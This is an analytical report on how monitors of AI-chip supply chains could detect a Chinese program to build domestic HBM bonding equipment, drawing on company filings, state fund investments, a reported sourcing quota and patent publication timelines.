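# Observable signs of a state program to build its own chip-packaging equipment

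## Why a home-made bonder matters and what monitors would be watching for

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of several DRAM dies. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of a computer, and a die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer. Makers of AI processors mount these stacks right beside the processor, because a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Almost all advanced chips bound for AI data centres contain HBM, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the American rule that restricts HBM exports.

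Building an HBM stack takes packaging equipment (machines that stack, join and connect finished dies), chiefly bonders. A few firms sell most of the bonders that memory makers use. A monitor, such as a treaty inspectorate, a government or a group of independent analysts, could therefore estimate how much HBM a country can package from the number of bonders it has bought. That estimate will be too low if the country starts building its own bonders. China is the documented case. Its government pays domestic firms to replace foreign chipmaking equipment, and its chip designers cannot freely buy HBM abroad.

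### How a manufacturer joins a stack

The stack has a base die at the bottom, which controls the memory, and DRAM dies on top. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through each die, and tiny solder balls called microbumps connect one die to the next. The first generation of HBM had four DRAM dies and the second had eight, according to the industry site SemiWiki. Counterpoint Research's *Hybrid Bonding Expands from Logic to Memory* (2026) gives 12 to 16 as the usual number by April 2026. Taller stacks need more joints, which means more work for bonders.

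A thermocompression bonder makes those joints by picking up a die, lining up its microbumps with the contacts below, then pressing and heating until the solder joins. ASMPT, which makes such machines, contrasts two processes. In one, the manufacturer coats each die with a film beforehand, and the bonder attaches the dies one at a time, forming the joints and filling the gap under each die in the same step. In the other, called mass reflow with molded underfill, the manufacturer heats the full stack together. The finished product gets rid of heat better, but the dies can warp and the gaps between them can come out uneven.

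A hybrid bonder joins copper and insulator surfaces directly, without bumps. The manufacturer first polishes both surfaces until they vary by no more than about 0.2 nanometres. The insulators then stick on contact, and heating to between 200 and 300°C makes the slightly recessed copper pads expand until they meet. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) gives these figures and explains why the bonder's speed matters so much for HBM. Bonding two whole wafers at once puts every defective die into a stack along with the good ones. HBM makers want to test dies first and stack only those that pass, so the machine has to place them one at a time.

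For HBM now in production, the thermocompression bonder is the machine to watch. Many in the industry had expected HBM4, the current generation, to need hybrid bonding. But in January 2026 JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, raised the permitted height of an HBM package from 720 to 775 micrometres, which left enough room to build 16-die stacks with microbumps. Tom's Hardware now expects hybrid bonding to arrive with HBM4E and HBM5, between 2027 and the end of the decade. China has another reason to want hybrid bonding: stacking older processors and memory very tightly might make up for the advanced lithography machines it cannot buy, though no Chinese foundry has yet demonstrated mass production of such parts.

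### Suppliers' sales as a measure of capacity

Because bonders place dies singly, their number and speed put a ceiling on output. If a plant has *N* bonders, each placing *r* dies an hour and running for a fraction *u* of the time, and if each stack needs *d* placements and a fraction *y* of stacks come out good, then

good stacks per hour = *N* × *r* × *u* × *y* ÷ *d*.

Besi, a Dutch toolmaker, rates its hybrid bonders at close to 2,000 dies an hour. At that speed, one machine running nonstop could complete about 167 twelve-die stacks an hour before losses. A thermocompression bonder has a different rate, but the calculation is the same. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) puts yields of HBM3E, an earlier generation than HBM4, at 20 to 30 percent for CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, and at about 70 percent for the South Korean firm SK hynix. If all of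 those losses arose in stacking, the machine would produce about 117 good stacks an hour at SK hynix's yield and about 42 at a yield of 25 percent. A count of bonders therefore gives an upper limit on production, and a monitor needs to know something about the plant to estimate actual output.

The count looks practical because few firms would have to supply the numbers. Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea holds 71.2 percent of the market for HBM thermocompression bonders, a figure that 아시아경제's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 '2.5D TC 본더' 첫 공개* (2026) credits to the research firm TechInsights. The article is based on a Hanmi announcement and does not specify whether the share is of revenue or machines, so the figure is better evidence of dominance than of any exact number of tools. Hsiao (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*, describes memory makers around the world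 as dependent on the company, which warns that demand could exceed supply from 2027. Wang (2026), in *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents*, reports that Hanmi and a South Korean competitor, Hanwha Semitech, are fighting in a Seoul court over bonder patents. A monitor with the order books of perhaps half a dozen companies would see nearly every new machine that crosses a border.

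Counting bonders would extend an idea already common in writing about AI agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips through their narrow supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM for the frontier, and suggests tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. An exception in the American rule of 2024 already does this on a small scale. Exporters may ship older equipment to certain restricted factories if they notify the Bureau of Industry and Security 45 days ahead, report each installation within 30 days and confirm once a year that the equipment is not making advanced chips. The bureau expected sellers to file 306 installation reports a year, which amount to a register of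 machines by location.

Even where every bonder is foreign, such a register would contain errors, because some machines do other work. *한미반도체, HBM TC본더 넘어 2.5D 패키징 공략 본격화* (조, 2026) describes thermocompression bonders spreading from memory stacking to the step that mounts processors and HBM together in one package. But a monitor with access to the suppliers could correct for that by asking what each model does and who bought it.

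Nobody abroad can make the same correction for a domestic bonder, because the machine never passes through customs and no foreign company has an invoice for it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names local manufacture as the way around customs monitoring of AI chips, and the same applies to the tools that package them. The country would then have unmonitored capacity, meaning packaging output from tools that no monitor has counted. Foreign sales figures would not show how much of it there is, since a fall in imports could mean either that the country had stopped expanding or that it had found a supplier at home.

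A home-made bonder would not necessarily end supply-chain monitoring, because an AI processor also needs advanced logic dies, where the bottlenecks are tighter. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines and that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic. They judge that a covert factory could not produce frontier AI chips today. This argument is weaker for memory. CXMT already runs three DRAM factories, each able to process around 100,000 wafers a month, so China has a large domestic source of DRAM, even if most of it is not HBM grade. If a country with such a supply can also stack dies with its own tools, monitors lose a foreign dependency they could have used.

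### An export ban, and no agreement

The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since 2 December 2024, when a Bureau of Industry and Security rule took effect, although exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions. The rule covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. Sellers need a licence, and the bureau presumes it will refuse one if the buyer is headquartered in China. The rule also covers HBM made abroad with American technology, so it can bind SK hynix and Samsung. It does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, which other controls cover. The ban was still in place in November 2026, when Tom's Hardware knew of no Chinese manufacturer able to produce HBM in volume.

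An export ban is one government's policy, and China has agreed to nothing under it. No international agreement limiting AI chips is in force, as far as the public record up to late November 2026 shows. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals in July 2026, none of which had been adopted. In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The official wording quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provides for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but does not mention chips. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement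 from the meeting includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

So a Chinese company that builds a bonder today breaks no treaty, and it has an obvious commercial reason to build one, since its customers cannot import the finished memory. Evidence of toolmaking helps monitors judge capacity, but it is very weak evidence of any intention to cheat, because there is no agreement to cheat on. The firms that produce this evidence also have no treaty violation to hide, though they may be discreet for fear of American sanctions.

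### Six stages of a toolmaking program

Press reports often treat a funded project, a machine on a stand and a machine at work in a factory as the same thing, though years can separate them. It helps to divide a program into six stages and define the event that ends each.

| Stage | What is happening | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and funding | A government or company commits money to building a bonder | Engineers begin work on a particular machine |
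| Development | Engineers design the machine and test its parts | A complete machine joins dies |
| Prototype | The machine works on the toolmaker's own premises | A chipmaker puts it on a production line |
| Customer verification | The chipmaker tries the machine with its own dies and process | The chipmaker accepts it and orders more |
| Repeat orders | The chipmaker pays for further machines after the trial | The machines arrive and start production |
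| Installed capacity | The machines turn out stacks in a known or unknown plant | |

Even established toolmakers face a wide gap between prototype and product. Hanmi presented its Wide TC Bonder, designed for larger memory dies, in Shanghai in March 2026 and planned to launch it in the second half of the year. By October the launch had moved to 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*). Hanmi was the market leader and was extending a product line it already sold, so a newcomer should expect longer delays. A monitor who counts from a tool's first exhibition will tend to expect capacity too soon.

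A company can also be at different stages with different machines. *한화세미텍, 차세대 패키징 승부…FOPLP 장비 첫 공개* (조, 2026) reports that Hanwha Semitech developed a hybrid bonder in February 2026 and took it to a trade fair in September, while its thermocompression bonder had entered volume production in 2025 and was still winning orders. A monitor has to judge each type of machine separately, because progress on one can easily be mistaken for progress on the other.

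Customer verification determines whether a prototype is adopted. The chipmaker runs the tool on its own line, with its own dies, and measures the results. Hanmi had to pass this step at a Taiwanese foundry before it could supply packaging machines there. *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보* (이, 2026) reports that this was the first time a South Korean machine of that kind had passed the foundry's qualification for mass production.

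A repeat order is stronger evidence than a first one. A state-backed memory maker may buy one domestic machine because officials want it to, then leave it idle. Buying twenty more after a trial commits floor space and output to the tool. Political pressure could still produce the second order, so yields matter too. Orders also don't add capacity until the machines arrive and technicians set them up, which may have to wait for the plant to be finished.

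### Signs, lags and warning

A sign is a record or event, visible from outside, that is more likely if a toolmaking program has reached a given stage than if it has not. The larger the ratio of those two probabilities, the stronger the sign. A bonder displayed at a trade fair is a fairly strong sign that a prototype exists, since a company without one has little to show. It is a weak sign of repeat orders, because firms exhibit machines both before and after they find buyers.

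Publication lag is the time between an event in the program and the day an outsider can see a trace of it. It varies with the kind of record, and some events never leave a visible trace. Hanmi's sale to the Taiwanese foundry became news only through industry sources. The parties kept the buyer's name and the contract's size private, and 이 estimates that the order fell just below the value at which South Korean rules require disclosure. Since an ordinary sale by a listed company in an open economy can stay out of the official record, the absence of a filing about a Chinese sale does not prove that no sale took place.

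Warning time is the time between a monitor's justified conclusion that a program is succeeding and the start of unmonitored capacity. Wasil and colleagues say any verification method should give "early and reliable warning signs", a standard they trace to American planning for nuclear control in 1946. They call a warning early if it comes before the state has gained a meaningful advantage, and reliable if a violation is very likely to be detected. These two requirements conflict here. A monitor who acts on the first grant of money has plenty of time but will often be wrong, since many funded projects fail. Waiting for repeat orders makes the conclusion much safer, but the first machines may be running before the monitor hears of the second batch. Warning time therefore depends on the lags involved, and it can be negative.

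### Three questions to keep apart

The existence of a program is usually the easiest thing to establish. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited substantial open-source and unclassified information that China was funding domestic producers of chipmaking equipment. When a state announces its industrial policy, a monitor may need only published documents. However, such evidence covers equipment in general, and a subsidy for etching machines doesn't show that a state is developing a bonder.

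It is harder to tell whether the tools work, and yields, which look like the most relevant evidence, can mislead. If CXMT's yields rose from 25 to 60 percent, that would show that CXMT had learned to stack memory, but not that it used domestic bonders, since a Chinese memory plant can also run on imported machines. Poor yields are just as ambiguous, because the fault may lie in the dies or the process. Only evidence that ties a particular domestic machine to a particular production line, such as an accepted trial followed by further purchases, bears directly on the tool.

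A monitor also needs to know how many tools are at each site, to replace the supplier count. Huawei sells an AI card with 112 gigabytes of HBM of its own design but does not disclose who makes the memory, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone is stacking the dies for that card, but an outsider cannot tell which plant does it or how many bonders the plant has.

Analysts can identify the owners of far more AI chips than they can locate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, that attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to a known owner. The institute's catalogue of large data centres accounts for the location of only 15 percent, even though these buildings draw many megawatts and need cooling equipment visible from orbit. A row of bonders inside an existing packaging plant has no comparable sign visible from outside.

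## State funds, purchasing rules and company filings

A company can spend years and hundreds of millions of yuan developing a bonder before it has one to sell. In China, part of that money comes from state funds that buy shares in the company. Stock exchanges require listed companies to announce certain deals, so outsiders can sometimes trace money from the Ministry of Finance to a particular bonder maker. Between September 2025 and October 2026, filings showed new money going into three bonder makers that already had machines: Piotech Jianke, Nuohe Jianwei and iSABers.

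### From the finance ministry to one toolmaker

The largest source of state money is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and 204.1 billion in 2019. Its third phase, Big Fund III, followed in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, then worth $47.5 billion. The Ministry of Finance holds the largest stake (Lim, 2024, *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*), and state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments hold others.

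Big Fund III invests through other funds, which buy shares in companies. It had made no direct investment in a chip company by January 2026, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Backs IC Substrate Maker AKM Meadville* (2026). One sub-fund, Guotou Jixin, invests in equipment and materials. Another, Huaxin Dingxin, covers advanced packaging and licensable chip designs, and a third buys shares in makers of AI processors, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). Of the three, only Guotou Jixin has invested in bonders. The table shows its investment in Piotech Jianke, a subsidiary of the listed toolmaker Piotech.

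| Date | Step | Public trace at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The finance ministry, state banks and local investment firms commit 344 billion yuan to Big Fund III | News reports |
| December 2024 | Guotou Jixin registers with 71 billion yuan, 99.9 percent of it from Big Fund III | Company registry |
| May 2025 | Appraisers value Piotech Jianke ahead of a deal | None known |
| 12 September 2025 | Piotech's board approves the deal | Stock-exchange filing dated 13 September |
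| 26 September 2025 | TrendForce, a market research firm, describes the deal in English | Trade press |

Industry sources told TrendForce that the RMB 450 million equipment investment was the first project Big Fund III had publicly disclosed, sixteen months after the fund's launch. Until then, an outside observer could tell only that the state wanted better chipmaking equipment. TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025) contrasts the fund's emphasis on equipment with the Big Fund's first phase, which put 60 to 70 percent of its capital into chip factories and only about 1 percent into equipment. But of the four companies that Guotou Jixin had backed by January 2026, TrendForce describes only Piotech Jianke as a maker of bonding equipment.

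The appraisal shows that the parties were preparing the deal by May 2025 at the latest, about four months before publication.

### What Piotech's filing gave away

A subsidiary of Piotech, which makes machines that deposit thin films on wafers, was seeking up to 1.04 billion yuan. Guotou Jixin would pay up to 450 million yuan for 12.7 percent of the shares and the right to nominate one of three directors. Piotech would contribute the same amount, including about 271 million yuan in earlier loans converted into shares. Employees would contribute up to 100 million yuan, a venture fund of the chipmaker Hua Hong 30 million, and a local fund 9.5 million.

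Piotech cited the Shanghai exchange's rules on related parties, not the presence of a state investor, as its reason for putting the deal to its shareholders. Related parties are people or firms with ties to the company's own managers or owners. Piotech's general manager runs a partnership through which employees own part of the subsidiary, so Piotech was investing alongside a related party. Dealings of this type over the previous twelve months had also passed 30 million yuan and 1 percent of Piotech's total assets, the thresholds above which shareholders must vote. If the employee share scheme had been organised differently, there might have been much less public information about the same investment.

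According to the filing, Piotech Jianke had launched hybrid bonders that join whole wafers and others that place single dies on a wafer, along with equipment to prepare surfaces and measure alignment. It had shipped products to makers of advanced memory, logic chips and image sensors. In terms of the six stages set out earlier, at least some of these products had reached a customer. The new money would pay for product development, production capacity and running costs.

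The state's investment therefore came late. Piotech Jianke dates from September 2020, and its parent, Piotech, had signed the loan agreement in June 2024. Piotech had also received support from the Big Fund's first phase, which identified it as an equipment target as early as 2014. A monitor who took the September 2025 deal as the start of a bonder program would have dated the program about five years too late.

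Piotech Jianke's accounts are harder to interpret. The company had revenue of 97.3 million yuan in 2024 and none in the first quarter of 2025. TrendForce puts its revenue for the first half of 2025 at 1.15 million yuan, with a net loss of 37.5 million. A firm that sells a few expensive machines a year can easily have a quarter without a sale. Toolmakers also commonly book a sale only once the customer accepts the machine, so several machines could be on trial in a period with no revenue. But the figures would be the same if customers had tried the bonders and decided not to buy more. Piotech gave no count of machines shipped or accepted, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

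The valuation is also inconclusive. Appraisers estimated the company's value at 2.53 billion yuan based on its expected earnings and 222 million yuan based on its assets. The gap shows that the investors expected sales to grow, but one of the two largest investors was a state fund with a policy to carry out, and the other was the parent company. Hua Hong's 30 million yuan investment is a small sign of interest from a possible customer.

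Piotech also did not mention HBM. "Advanced memory" could mean 3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives. Manufacturers already use hybrid bonding to mass-produce 3D NAND, according to an expert quoted in Securities Daily's *混合键合设备国产化驶入快车道* (2026). TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade site ijiwei, later described the subsidiary as a developer of hybrid bonders for HBM. The filing lists no thermocompression bonders, the machines that stack the HBM now in production, so if the deal was evidence about HBM at all, it concerned a later generation.

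Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that analysts also link Chinese interest in hybrid bonding to the export controls on advanced chipmaking tools. A state that cared only about logic chips could therefore have made the same investment.

The parties had not signed anything. Piotech warned investors that the sums and even the list of shareholders might change, so every amount in the filing is a maximum. On 13 September 2025 a monitor knew only of a plan to invest and would have needed a later filing or a registry entry to confirm that the money had moved.

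### Nuohe Jianwei's eighteen quiet months

Naura, a leading Chinese supplier of chipmaking equipment, announced on 15 October 2026 that it would pay 405 million yuan ($60.5 million) for Nuohe Jianwei, a Beijing company that builds hybrid bonders. The seller was a fund that Naura had helped create.

Naura described the plan for that fund in a December 2024 filing. The fund would raise up to 3 billion yuan, with Naura contributing 510 million to the first 2.5 billion. Beijing's state asset manager would add 500 million, as would funds run by investment companies from each of two technology districts in the city, Yizhuang and Zhongguancun. Naura's chairman would sit on the investment committee. The fund's purpose was to buy into firms that make chip equipment, parts, materials, software and components, a list that does not mention bonding.

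Nuohe Jianwei registered in April 2025 with capital of 350 million yuan, according to *设备龙头北方华创4.05亿收购诺合键维，先进封装布局提速* (张, 2026). It then bought an existing hybrid-bonder business, including its equipment, intellectual property and research team, according to *北方华创拟超4亿元并购诺合键维* (证券时报, 2026). Neither article names the previous owner. Engineers had therefore been working on this bonder before Nuohe Jianwei existed, but these records don't show when the program began.

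The earliest press coverage found so far is 张's article, which went online at 21:28 on the day of the announcement, eighteen months after the company registered. Naura reported that the firm's machines could align dies to within nanometres and had won repeat orders, and that several other leading customers were testing them or discussing orders. By that account, the company had already passed four of the six stages when it first appeared in the news.

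Yicai Global's *China's Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (2026) nevertheless describes the startup as not yet in mass production, and Naura attributed the startup's low revenue to a product still in development, validation and market introduction. The startup could still have received a repeat order, since that requires only one customer to buy a second machine. Naura did not name the customer or give a number, so the claim shows little more than that one buyer was satisfied enough to come back.

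Still, the accounts reveal what the program cost. Nuohe Jianwei lost 29.9 million yuan in 2025 and 9.4 million in the first half of 2026. Subtracting those losses from its registered capital gives

350 − 29.9 − 9.4 = 310.7 million yuan,

which matches the 311 million yuan in net assets that Naura reported for the end of June. The simplest explanation is that its owners paid in the full 350 million yuan and added little afterwards. So about $52 million was enough to buy a hybrid-bonder business and run it for more than a year, with most of the value still on the books. The previous owner's spending would come on top.

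A monitor could perhaps have found Nuohe Jianwei sooner, since Chinese company registrations are public and analysts read them. When Guotou Jixin bought into AKM Meadville, which makes the boards that packages sit on, the shareholder change entered the registry on 11 December 2025. TrendForce reported it 22 days later, on 2 January 2026, using the database Tianyancha. To find Nuohe Jianwei, a monitor would have had to take the Beijing fund's name from Naura's 2024 filing and keep checking which companies the fund owned.

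The registry's descriptions of what a company does would have helped very little. Piotech Jianke's entry covers the manufacture and sale of "special equipment" for semiconductor devices and doesn't mention bonding. The names are more useful, because both companies' Chinese names include 键, the first character of 键合 ("bonding"). The character also means "key", so a search for it would return many irrelevant firms, but few of them would have 350 million yuan in capital and a state equipment fund as owner.

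These cases show two separate delays, one before a record becomes public and one before someone notices it. Nuohe Jianwei may have left a public trace within weeks of its creation, but nobody seems to have connected it with bonders for a year and a half. More staff could shorten the second delay but would also produce many false leads.

### AMEC's stake in iSABers

iSABers is the most relevant of the three firms to HBM as manufacturers build it today, because it sells thermocompression bonders as well as hybrid ones. It also bonds wafers for customers as a service. TrendForce's *Chinese Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers Draw in New Investment* (2026) reported in March 2026 that the company had raised about 500 million yuan. AMEC, a listed Chinese maker of etching equipment, led the round together with Fortera Capital, and the investment arm of the carmaker BAIC took part. The money was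 for research, new products, staff and more manufacturing capacity.

On 13 October 2026 AMEC announced that a subsidiary would invest up to 35 million yuan in iSABers. Securities Daily says the money is for developing, marketing and delivering equipment including hybrid bonders and atomic-beam machines. This is a slightly better sign of progress than a research budget would be, because a company spends money on delivery only when it has buyers or expects them soon.

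AMEC's filing covers 35 million yuan, while the March funding round was about fourteen times larger. TrendForce doesn't give the round's exact total or each investor's share. A monitor who relied on exchange filings alone would have had a poor idea of how much money the company had. Neither source breaks down the spending by type of bonder, so outsiders can't tell how much went to thermocompression machines.

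The iSABers investors were a mix of industrial and financial firms, and none of the sources describes the round as a state decision. A domestic toolmaker can therefore grow with little visible help from the central government. This makes no difference to a monitor who wants to count machines, because a bonder's ability to stack memory doesn't depend on who financed it.

### The reported 50 percent rule

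The Chinese government funds toolmakers and also steers customers toward them. *China Imposes 50% Local Sourcing Rule for Chipmakers* (2025) reports that chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must show that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. The government has not published the rule. Officials told companies about it over several months and asked for proof in the form of procurement tenders, the documents in which a plant invites and compares suppliers' bids.

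Officials reject applications below the 50 percent threshold for domestic equipment but allow exceptions, with more leeway for advanced production lines where domestic tools are scarce, according to Infrastructure Brief's *China sets 50% local chip equipment mandate*. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* adds that Chinese firms cannot make enough lithography machines. The eventual aim is 100 percent, according to Stocktwits' *China Makes 50% Domestic Equipment Mandatory For New Semiconductor Plants*. Khan (2025), in *China Mandates 50% Domestic Equipment Rule for Chipmakers to Accelerate Self-Reliance*, expects the threshold to rise as domestic tools improve and says tougher targets could follow for memory.

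All of these accounts draw on the same Reuters story, so they count as one report with three anonymous sources. In June 2026, a TrendForce analyst gave some further support, telling Electronics360 that the authorities were requiring a minimum share of domestic tools before licensing new wafer fabs (*Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them*, 2026). She gave no percentage and may have been relying on the same news.

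If the rule works as Reuters describes, the Chinese authorities have a file on every approved plant that shows which suppliers it chose. The American installation reports discussed earlier record foreign machines at certain factories, and these files would cover domestic machines too. They would give inspectors a good starting point under a future agreement. For now, the government whose capacity a monitor wants to measure holds the files, and outsiders see only the tenders that chipmakers choose or have to publish.

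The rule is also very weak evidence about bonders. A new memory plant that needs 200 machines, ten of them bonders, could reach 50 percent by buying 100 Chinese machines for etching, cleaning and deposition, where TrendForce finds domestic suppliers strongest, and still import all ten bonders. The published accounts don't specify whether officials count machines or money, but a plant could make the same substitution either way. The accounts also refer to chipmakers and wafer fabs, so it is unclear whether a separate packaging plant has to comply.

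A purchasing quota makes each domestic order weaker evidence that the tool works. As an invented example, suppose a monitor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain Chinese bonder is good enough for production. Without a quota, a chipmaker would order a good bonder with probability 0.8 and a poor one with probability 0.1. An order is then eight times as likely if the bonder is good, so the monitor's estimate should rise to 67 percent. With a quota, the chipmaker needs Chinese machines anyway, so it might order a good bonder with probability 0.9 and a poor one with probability 0.45. An order is then only twice as likely if the bonder is good, so the estimate should rise to 33 percent.

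But the quota also makes the bonder more likely to succeed. Engineers fix a new tool by watching it fail on a customer's line, and a chipmaker under pressure to buy Chinese tools will give an immature machine more time there. Monitors should therefore raise their estimate of how often domestic tools will succeed, while treating any single order with more suspicion.

Shared ownership has a similar effect. The Big Fund's second phase holds about 8.7 percent of the DRAM maker CXMT, and its first two phases together hold over 23 percent of YMTC, the country's main flash-memory maker, according to figures TrendForce collected in August 2026. Big Fund III now holds part of a bonder maker as well, so the state has stakes in both buyer and seller and could arrange an order that neither company would have agreed to on commercial grounds.

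### How far money can be trusted as a sign

Funding is good evidence that a program exists. A firm that raises hundreds of millions of yuan to develop bonders is almost certainly trying to build them, and its directors are legally responsible for the filing in which it reports this. That responsibility makes audited revenue and investors' names fairly dependable. Phrases such as Naura's "strong market competitiveness" are much less dependable because no auditor can check them.

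State funding is poor evidence of success, because state investors in Chinese chipmaking have backed both successes and failures. Lim counts among the Big Fund's successes YMTC and SMIC, the foundry that made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei despite American controls. But in 2022 China's anti-corruption agency opened investigations into the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments, and prosecutors charged the latter with bribery in March 2024. Lim also describes the failure of Wuhan Hongxin, a would-be rival to TSMC backed by the Wuhan city government. It began building in early 2018 and closed in June 2021 without selling a chip, after fraud and malpractice had caused a huge financial shortfall. Lim's account does not mention Big Fund money, so the case illustrates the risks of state-backed chip projects in general.

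A monitor would like to know what fraction of funded toolmakers end up with a machine that chipmakers keep buying. TrendForce cites a count of 23 companies and 75 projects for the Big Fund's first phase, but gives no tally of outcomes. Even a full tally would help little with bonders, because only about 1 percent of that phase's money, roughly 1.4 billion yuan, went to equipment. Piotech did well after early support, and its deposition machines are now common in Chinese fabs. According to a broker's note quoted by 张, Piotech has also received repeat orders for a hybrid bonder, but the note gives no date or customer, so there is no way to tell from it whether the 2025 investment made any difference.

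The sums are also very small beside the funds they come from. Guotou Jixin's 450 million yuan is 0.13 percent of Big Fund III and 0.6 percent of Guotou Jixin's own capital. By comparison, Piotech planned a share sale of 4.6 billion yuan in the same year, mainly for a new equipment factory, according to TrendForce's *Multi-Billion Boost Powers China’s 2025 Chip Equipment Drive* (2025). The Guotou Jixin investment, Nuohe Jianwei's capital and the iSABers round total about 1.3 billion yuan, or 0.4 percent of Big Fund III, and most of that came from other investors. A bonder program could therefore begin or double in size without visibly changing the national totals.

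Bonders are cheap to develop compared with the factories that use them. Yicai Global reports that the research firm Yole Group expects the market for hybrid bonding equipment to reach only $397 million in 2030. To hide a program the size of Nuohe Jianwei, a government would have to conceal about as much money as a medium-sized company raises in one funding round.

Whether a deal is disclosed depends on who pays for it. Piotech, Naura and AMEC published these deals because they are listed companies, and the first two deals also fell under related-party rules because the parties were connected. The Beijing fund and Nuohe Jianwei had no such duty, so their purchase of a complete bonder business went unnoticed until a listed company bought the result. If CXMT and YMTC keep raising money from public investors, their filings as tool buyers may fill part of the gap.

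A company's internal spending is even harder to find. Naura launched its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, seven months before it agreed to buy Nuohe Jianwei. A company can fund such a machine from its ordinary research budget, with no deal to announce. Huawei, which already uses HBM of its own design, has no listed shares. If it built a bonder with its own revenue, there would be no investment filing for a monitor to find.

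## Patent filings and job advertisements

A company that finances its own bonder still has to hire engineers, and it will probably want to stop competitors from copying their work. Job advertisements and patent applications can therefore reveal a program that doesn't appear in stock-exchange filings. Both also come from the development stage, earlier than most of the deals described above. Advertisements are public immediately, but the Chinese patent office normally publishes applications only after 18 months.

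### How a patent application becomes public

A Chinese company can protect a new machine with an invention patent or a utility model. Invention patents cover products and processes, while utility models cover only the shape or structure of a product. A firm could therefore use a utility model for a new bond head (the part that holds a die and presses it down) but not for a bonding recipe.

China's patent office, CNIPA, checks that an invention application is in order, then publishes it promptly once 18 months have passed since filing, under Article 34 of the law translated in China Justice Observer's *Patent Law of China (2020)* (2020). CNIPA's *What is the earlier publication?* (2014) explains that this system gives applicants time to judge an invention's prospects before they pay for a full examination. They have three years to request one. A monitor therefore usually reads the application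 before an examiner has decided whether the idea is new.

The applicant can also ask for early publication, and the office must then publish the application as soon as it finishes the preliminary check. This rule is in the regulations that took effect in January 2024, according to China IP Law Update's *Translation of China's Amended Implementing Regulations of the Patent Law*.

Five bonding applications published between 5 and 12 May 2026 show how much the delay varies. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a vacuum thermocompression bonder for Keerxun, a Shenzhen company. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a bonding process at the foundry Hua Hong. Xia (2026) worked on the controls of a wafer bonder at a Shanghai research centre, and Min (2026) worked on a laser bonder for the packaging company STATS ChipPAC. Pu (2026) applied for *Substrate bonding device* as a private individual.

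| Application | Subject | Filed | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Thermocompression bonder | 10 April 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 32 days |
| Cao and colleagues | Wafer-bonding process | 22 January 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 106 days |
| Xia | Control method for a wafer bonder | 29 October 2024 | 5 May 2026 | 18 months |
| Min | Laser bonder | 29 October 2024 | 5 May 2026 | 18 months |
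| Pu | Substrate bonder | 24 April 2023 | 12 May 2026 | 3 years |

Keerxun's application would ordinarily have stayed unpublished until October 2027. Companies have commercial reasons to publish sooner, since the law lets an applicant ask anyone using the invention for payment once the application is public. A company that wanted to keep quiet would not request early publication. Pu's record includes no reason for the three-year delay. The application may have been split off from an earlier one, which would explain the delay because such an application keeps the original filing date.

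A company that files an improved version of a patent application within twelve months of the first can claim the first version's filing date. The patent office then counts the 18 months from that date, so it may publish the improved version as little as six months after the company filed it.

Utility models have no 18-month wait. The office grants them after only a preliminary check and announces the grant, so they are often the first documents an outsider sees. A company may file for a utility model and an invention patent on the same device on the same day if it declares this. The office must include the declaration in its announcement of the utility model, so a monitor who reads it knows to expect a second application.

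Inventions that touch on national security may never appear in published patents. A separate defence agency examines applications that concern national defence. If the patent office thinks an application affects other major state interests, it treats the application as confidential and informs the applicant. The regulations require a certificate and a public announcement for an ordinary patent, but for a confidential one they require a certificate and an entry in the register and don't mention an announcement.

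Chinese companies must also request a confidentiality review before they seek a patent abroad, and a company that skips it cannot get a Chinese patent for the same invention. The patent office has four months to decide, or six in complicated cases. A Chinese bonder patent published in the United States should therefore have passed this review. While such patents keep appearing, the government presumably sees no need to keep the technology in them secret.

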